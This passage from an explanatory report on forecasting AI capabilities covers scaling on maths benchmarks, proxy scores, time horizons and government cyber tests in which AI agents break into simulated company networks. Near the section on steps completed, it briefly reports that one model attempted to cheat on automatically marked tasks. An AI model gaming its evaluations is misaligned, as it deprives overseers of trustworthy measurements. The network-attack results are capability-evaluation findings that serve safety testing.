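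| Test and family | Billions of parameters | Scores without hints, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.175%, 0.665%, 3.3%, 7.7%, 11.5%, 13.3% |
| AIME, Gemma-3 | 0.27, 1, 4, 12, 27 | 0.103%, 0.484%, 10.5%, 17.2%, 22.7% |
| HLE, Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 2.1%, 2.6%, 3.2%, 2.9%, 3.0%, 2.4% |
| HLE, Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 2.6%, 2.2%, 3.5%, 2.8%, 4.3%, 10.6% |

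On AIME, sampling many answers to each problem reveals a rise in scores with model size that an ordinary test would not show. With a single attempt at each of the 60 problems, the two smallest models in each family would usually score zero. However, the smallest Gemma-3 model does no better than picking numbers from 0 to 999 at random, which would score 0.1%.

The extra samples also improve forecasts. In their main forecasting experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues collected only ten answers per AIME problem. A sigmoid fitted to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for the largest, which actually scored 12% in that experiment. With 600 answers in total, the smallest model had about a 35% chance of getting none right, and a score of zero lets the fitted curve be almost arbitrarily steep. A sigmoid through the two heavily sampled scores in the table predicts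 22% for the largest model, an error of nine points instead of 88.

The same calculation for Gemma-3 gives about 20% for the largest model, which scored 22.7%. But it gives only 2.5% for the model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 10.5%, so the close prediction for the largest model is partly luck. These families are also less suitable than a model ladder, because their developers may have changed more than size between models.

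On HLE, by contrast, small models' scores did not usefully predict large models' scores. The sampling error on each score is at most 0.2 points, yet the largest Qwen2.5 model scores lower than the one with 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen3's scores rise and fall between 2.2% and 4.3% as the models get larger, then more than double at 32 billion parameters. Some of the small models' answers that were marked correct may have been wrong, since another language model graded them. If the grader accepted 2% of wrong answers, that alone would produce most of a score as low as 2.2%.

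Even when weak models can be ranked precisely, their order can depend on the score used. For each test, Van Adrichem and colleagues picked seven models whose true order they could establish by sampling many answers. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. On AIME, average accuracy and pass@k ranked the models in the same order up to 50 attempts. On HLE, $\tau$ between the two rankings fell from 0.62 at five attempts to 0.05 at 50.

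Average accuracy and the number of problems solved in repeated attempts can rank two models differently, and both rankings can be right. If one model always solves two of 100 problems and never solves the others, while another has a 1% chance on every problem, the first has the higher average accuracy, 2% against 1%. With 50 attempts per problem, the first still solves only two, but the second solves about 39. A forecaster has to decide which measure counts as progress before asking whether small models' scores predict large models' scores.

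### Fine-tuning and proxy scores

Extra training can also make a small model's partial ability visible. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Charlie Snell and colleagues in 2024, that trains each model on varying amounts of data from the task and fits a law with that amount as a variable. The law then gives the forecast for models without this extra training, just as setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast in the hint method. But training can teach new skills as well as reveal existing ones, as with the practice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, so the forecast depends on an accurate account of how the two effects combine.

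*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses a method that needs less compute. The researchers give a model an expert's solution and record how well it predicts each token. They combine ten measurements, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five choices, with eight ways of weighting the tokens. One of the most useful combinations measured how often the model's first choice matched the expert's on rare tokens. A model can score well on this even if it would never have reached the answer unaided.

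The researchers used these scores to extend a training run's accuracy curve over an 18-fold increase in computation, with roughly half the error of existing methods. In a separate experiment, they ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks. A weighted combination of proxy scores had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.54 for the best single proxy and 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. To choose the weights and the single proxy, the researchers needed real scores for some of the models on other benchmarks.

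In the hinting experiments, plain loss on the reference solution was a poor predictor of how models with near-zero scores ranked. Its agreement with the true ranking was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on HLE. These results partly answer Wei's question of whether a less strict score could predict exact-match results. Some such scores can, but the choice of score and its weighting need to be tested separately.

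### What each kind of measurement costs

| Method | Cost | Information gained | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More items | About $100/p$ answers to measure a success rate $p$ to within a tenth of its value, plus the cost of writing items | A more representative success rate | Can't separate skill from a guessing floor |
| More answers per item | About the same number of answers, with no new items | Pass rates for individual items | Says nothing about items outside the test |
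| Continuous score | One reading of each reference solution, with no answers to generate | Progress before the first success | Needs a reliable conversion to accuracy |
| Hints | Many answers at each hint level, plus worked solutions and sometimes a teacher | How close a failing model is to success | Models may differ in how well they use help |

How much hints reduce the number of attempts needed depends on what the tester wants to know. One truncated-solution attempt per problem ranked the seven weak models as well as about five ordinary attempts on AIME and six on HLE. Masking was no better than ordinary attempts for ranking them on AIME, because some model families benefited from the hints faster than others.

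Forecasting with logit mixing took about 690,000 answers for each amount of training computation, compared with 49,152 for the unhinted scores. It used 28 hint levels above zero, with 32 answers per problem at each level, across 256 problems and three seeds. Generating 690,000 more unhinted answers would have reduced the sampling error, which was already below 0.07 points, but left the 12-point forecasting error almost unchanged.

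## Frontier tests with only a few long tasks

Van Adrichem and colleagues could collect 49,152 answers for each amount of training computation because short maths answers are cheap to generate. Tests of AI agents cost far more. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. One attempt can take a day or more and cost hundreds of dollars, so testers may have results from only a dozen attempts at a single task.

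### Twelve attempts at one network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for agents to break into. Its hardest so far is Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure fault.

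If Sol also made 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 22%. (The $3/n$ shortcut gives 25% because it is less accurate for small $n$.) By the same reasoning, 12 successes out of 12 mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably above 78%. Even if the true rates were 22% and 78%, the gap would be 56 percentage points, so too few attempts can't explain the jump on this network.

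It does leave open how close Sol was to succeeding. Success rates of zero and 20% are both plausible, and the difference matters because an attacker can try again. At 20% per attempt, an attacker who tried ten times would get in at least once 89% of the time.

Narrowing that range by running more attempts is expensive. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the 3,000 attempts needed for a good chance of seeing a success would cost about half a million dollars at the lower price, and the 100,000 needed to measure its success rate well would cost about $17 million. Adding more networks would also take time, since the institute spent five months designing, building and securing this one.

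A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as attackers who already had a foothold. If gaining that foothold from outside would work only half the time, a score of 100% would fall to about 50%. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. If Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain why it did worse.

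Twelve attempts at one network provide 12 samples but only one test item. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, compares Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several sets of tasks.

| Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
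| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Here Sol scores well above zero on most of the tasks, and the newer model does two to four times as well. A row of 0% and 100% would greatly misrepresent the difference between them. But steady improvement in the average doesn't show that progress on any one task was gradual, as with the questions that Pythia models learned suddenly.

### Long tasks and the multi-token problem

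An attack that requires many steps resembles an answer that requires many correct tokens. If attacking a network takes 30 independent steps and every one must succeed, a model with a success rate of 95.1% per step would complete 22% of its runs, while a model with 99.2% would complete about 78%. A gain of four points per step would be enough to produce the smallest jump consistent with the Zero Energy results. But that gain would be a large improvement, because it would mean cutting the failure rate per step by a factor of about six.

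Agents can also notice a failed step and try it again, so the outcome depends on how long the tester lets them run. If each try at a step works half the time, an agent allowed up to five tries per step would complete a 32-step attack in 36% of its runs. With up to ten tries, it would complete 97%. A tester could therefore create an apparent jump in ability by doubling the budget, without changing the model. Thesis9 notes that the institute accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

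Counting steps is awkward when different agents take different routes, so a simpler version of the calculation uses time. If an agent has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$2^{-t/T},$$

where $t$ is the time a human expert would need and $T$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This is the exact-match formula again, with hours in place of tokens.

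| Length at which the model succeeds half the time | Success on a 5-hour task | Success on a 40-hour task | Chance of no success in 12 attempts at the 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 95% |
| 10 hours | 71% | 6% | 46% |
| 20 hours | 84% | 25% | 3% |
| 40 hours | 92% | 50% | 0.02% |

Each model in the table has twice the ability of the one before it. A tester with only the 40-hour task would probably see no successes from the weakest model, and quite possibly none from the next. In twelve attempts at 5-hour tasks, the weakest model would succeed about six times and the next model eight or nine times.

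The constant failure rate is a rough assumption. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, models made more mistakes per turn as the conversation grew, which would make long tasks harder than the formula implies. Retries have the opposite effect, because a mistake the agent can repair doesn't make it fail the task.

### Time horizons

The length $T$ is called the model's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates it in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) from 228 tasks, mostly in software. The tasks range from very short ones to ones that take an expert more than eight hours. METR relates each model's success to the time humans need for each task and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model that always fails at the longest tasks still gets a usable score because it succeeds at some of the shorter ones. Using tasks of many lengths therefore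 improves resolution without requiring thousands of attempts at a task that is too hard.

Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to be useful for forecasting performance on long agent tasks, but they have not tested this.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026 on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

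Estimates near the top of the range have been very uncertain, mainly because long tasks are scarce. METR's January set contained 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but testers had timed humans on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes on this set, with a 95% range of 170 to 729, making the upper limit 2.3 times the estimate. On the previous set, which had 14 long tasks, the upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate, so doubling the number of long tasks brought it much closer to the estimate.

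That improvement lasted only until the next model. Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the test, so its results reveal little about its upper limit, just as the results of a model that fails nearly every task reveal little about its lower limit. The score of 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy has the same weakness, since a model with a true success rate of either 80% or 99.9% could get it.

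The choice of tasks also affects the estimates, and more attempts at the same tasks would not reveal this effect. When METR moved to the larger set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Measuring ability by time horizon can itself create an apparent jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase. METR's estimates rise from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes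 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Part of that rise falls in the range where difficulty is nearly flat, so it probably exaggerates how much the models improved.

Time horizons are harder to measure at higher success rates. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon for 99% success would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. The tasks would have to be so short because, under the constant-failure formula, a model with a 5-hour time horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

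Automatic marking adds another source of error. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated its attempts to cheat.

### Steps completed and full success

Partial credit for an agent usually means counting the milestones it reaches. The AI Security Institute's test network The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

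| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs completed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 |

Mythos Preview had an ability that its predecessors lacked if only completion counts, but measured in steps it got about 40% further than the next best model. The completion scores are also weak evidence of a difference, because two models with the same true completion rate of 20% could plausibly score 0 out of 10 and 3 out of 10.

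Step counts are useful for forecasting only if they predict completion. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a 95.3% success rate per step and a 22% chance of finishing. An average of 22 steps would imply 97.6% and 46%. Both models finished less often than that. Ten runs are too few to reject the assumption of equal difficulty, since a model with a 22% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time. But a more likely explanation for the shortfall is that the steps differ in difficulty. If every run stopped at the same obstacle after 16 steps, the average would still be 16, but the chance of finishing would be zero. A list of where each run stopped would distinguish these cases.

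The time-based formula doesn't do clearly better. METR estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, which implies a 31% chance of completing a 20-hour task. A model with that chance would fail ten times in a row only 2% of the time. At the bottom of METR's range, 5.3 hours, the chance is 7%, and ten straight failures would be unsurprising. METR's tasks are also mostly software engineering, and skill at that may not carry over fully to hacking.

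A milestone shows where an agent got stuck, but not how well it could do the later steps. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but the institute pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The failure was therefore weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later checkpoint of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Someone who took the step count as a measure of the whole attack would have underestimated how close the model was to success.

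Testers also need to know an attack's route before they can set milestones. Zero Energy has no planted route, unlike The Last Ones, so the Astra models had to find their own way in by forming and testing hypotheses and building tools. Boaz Barak's objection to partial credit applies here, because testers can't list the steps of an attack that nobody has worked out yet.

An agent that passes every automatic check may still not have fully succeeded. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions follow-up work in which agents did substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole.

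Once models succeed in every run, the time they take can serve as a graded score. Both Astra models succeeded in every Zero Energy run, so their success rates show no improvement, but the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4.

### Comparing releases instead of a model ladder

Under the constant-failure formula, a rise in the success rate on one task from at most 22% to at least 78% means the time horizon grew about sixfold or more. Applying the same conversion to Irregular's averages gives growth of 1.6 to 4.3 times, though the conversion is only rough for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. At METR's 3.6 months per doubling, a sixfold rise would take more than nine months, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out about four months after Sol.

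That doesn't establish a break in the trend. Sol belongs to a cheaper line of OpenAI models than Astra, so the two differ in product line as well as generation. OpenAI also describes new techniques for training Astra to refuse forbidden requests. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for its test, but models trained differently can still differ in ability for reasons unrelated to scale. Even a new checkpoint of the same model can change the result. Yellow reports that the later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, although two equally capable models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time.

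Forecasters can still extrapolate from one release date to the next, but their record is mixed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months for hacking tasks, then cut it to 4.7 months in February 2026. The institute also expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. In January, Cotra forecast that the best software time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this far too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to Cotra's original figure, but measured it on different tasks.

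These forecasts are about dates, and progress by a given date reflects growth in scale together with every improvement in training, tools and prompting. To find out whether scale alone produces a jump on long tasks, a developer would need to run a model ladder on tasks of many lengths, with several attempts at each. The Delphi models are too weak for this. The largest solved only a quarter of its school maths problems, so the whole ladder would almost certainly score zero on a network like Zero Energy.
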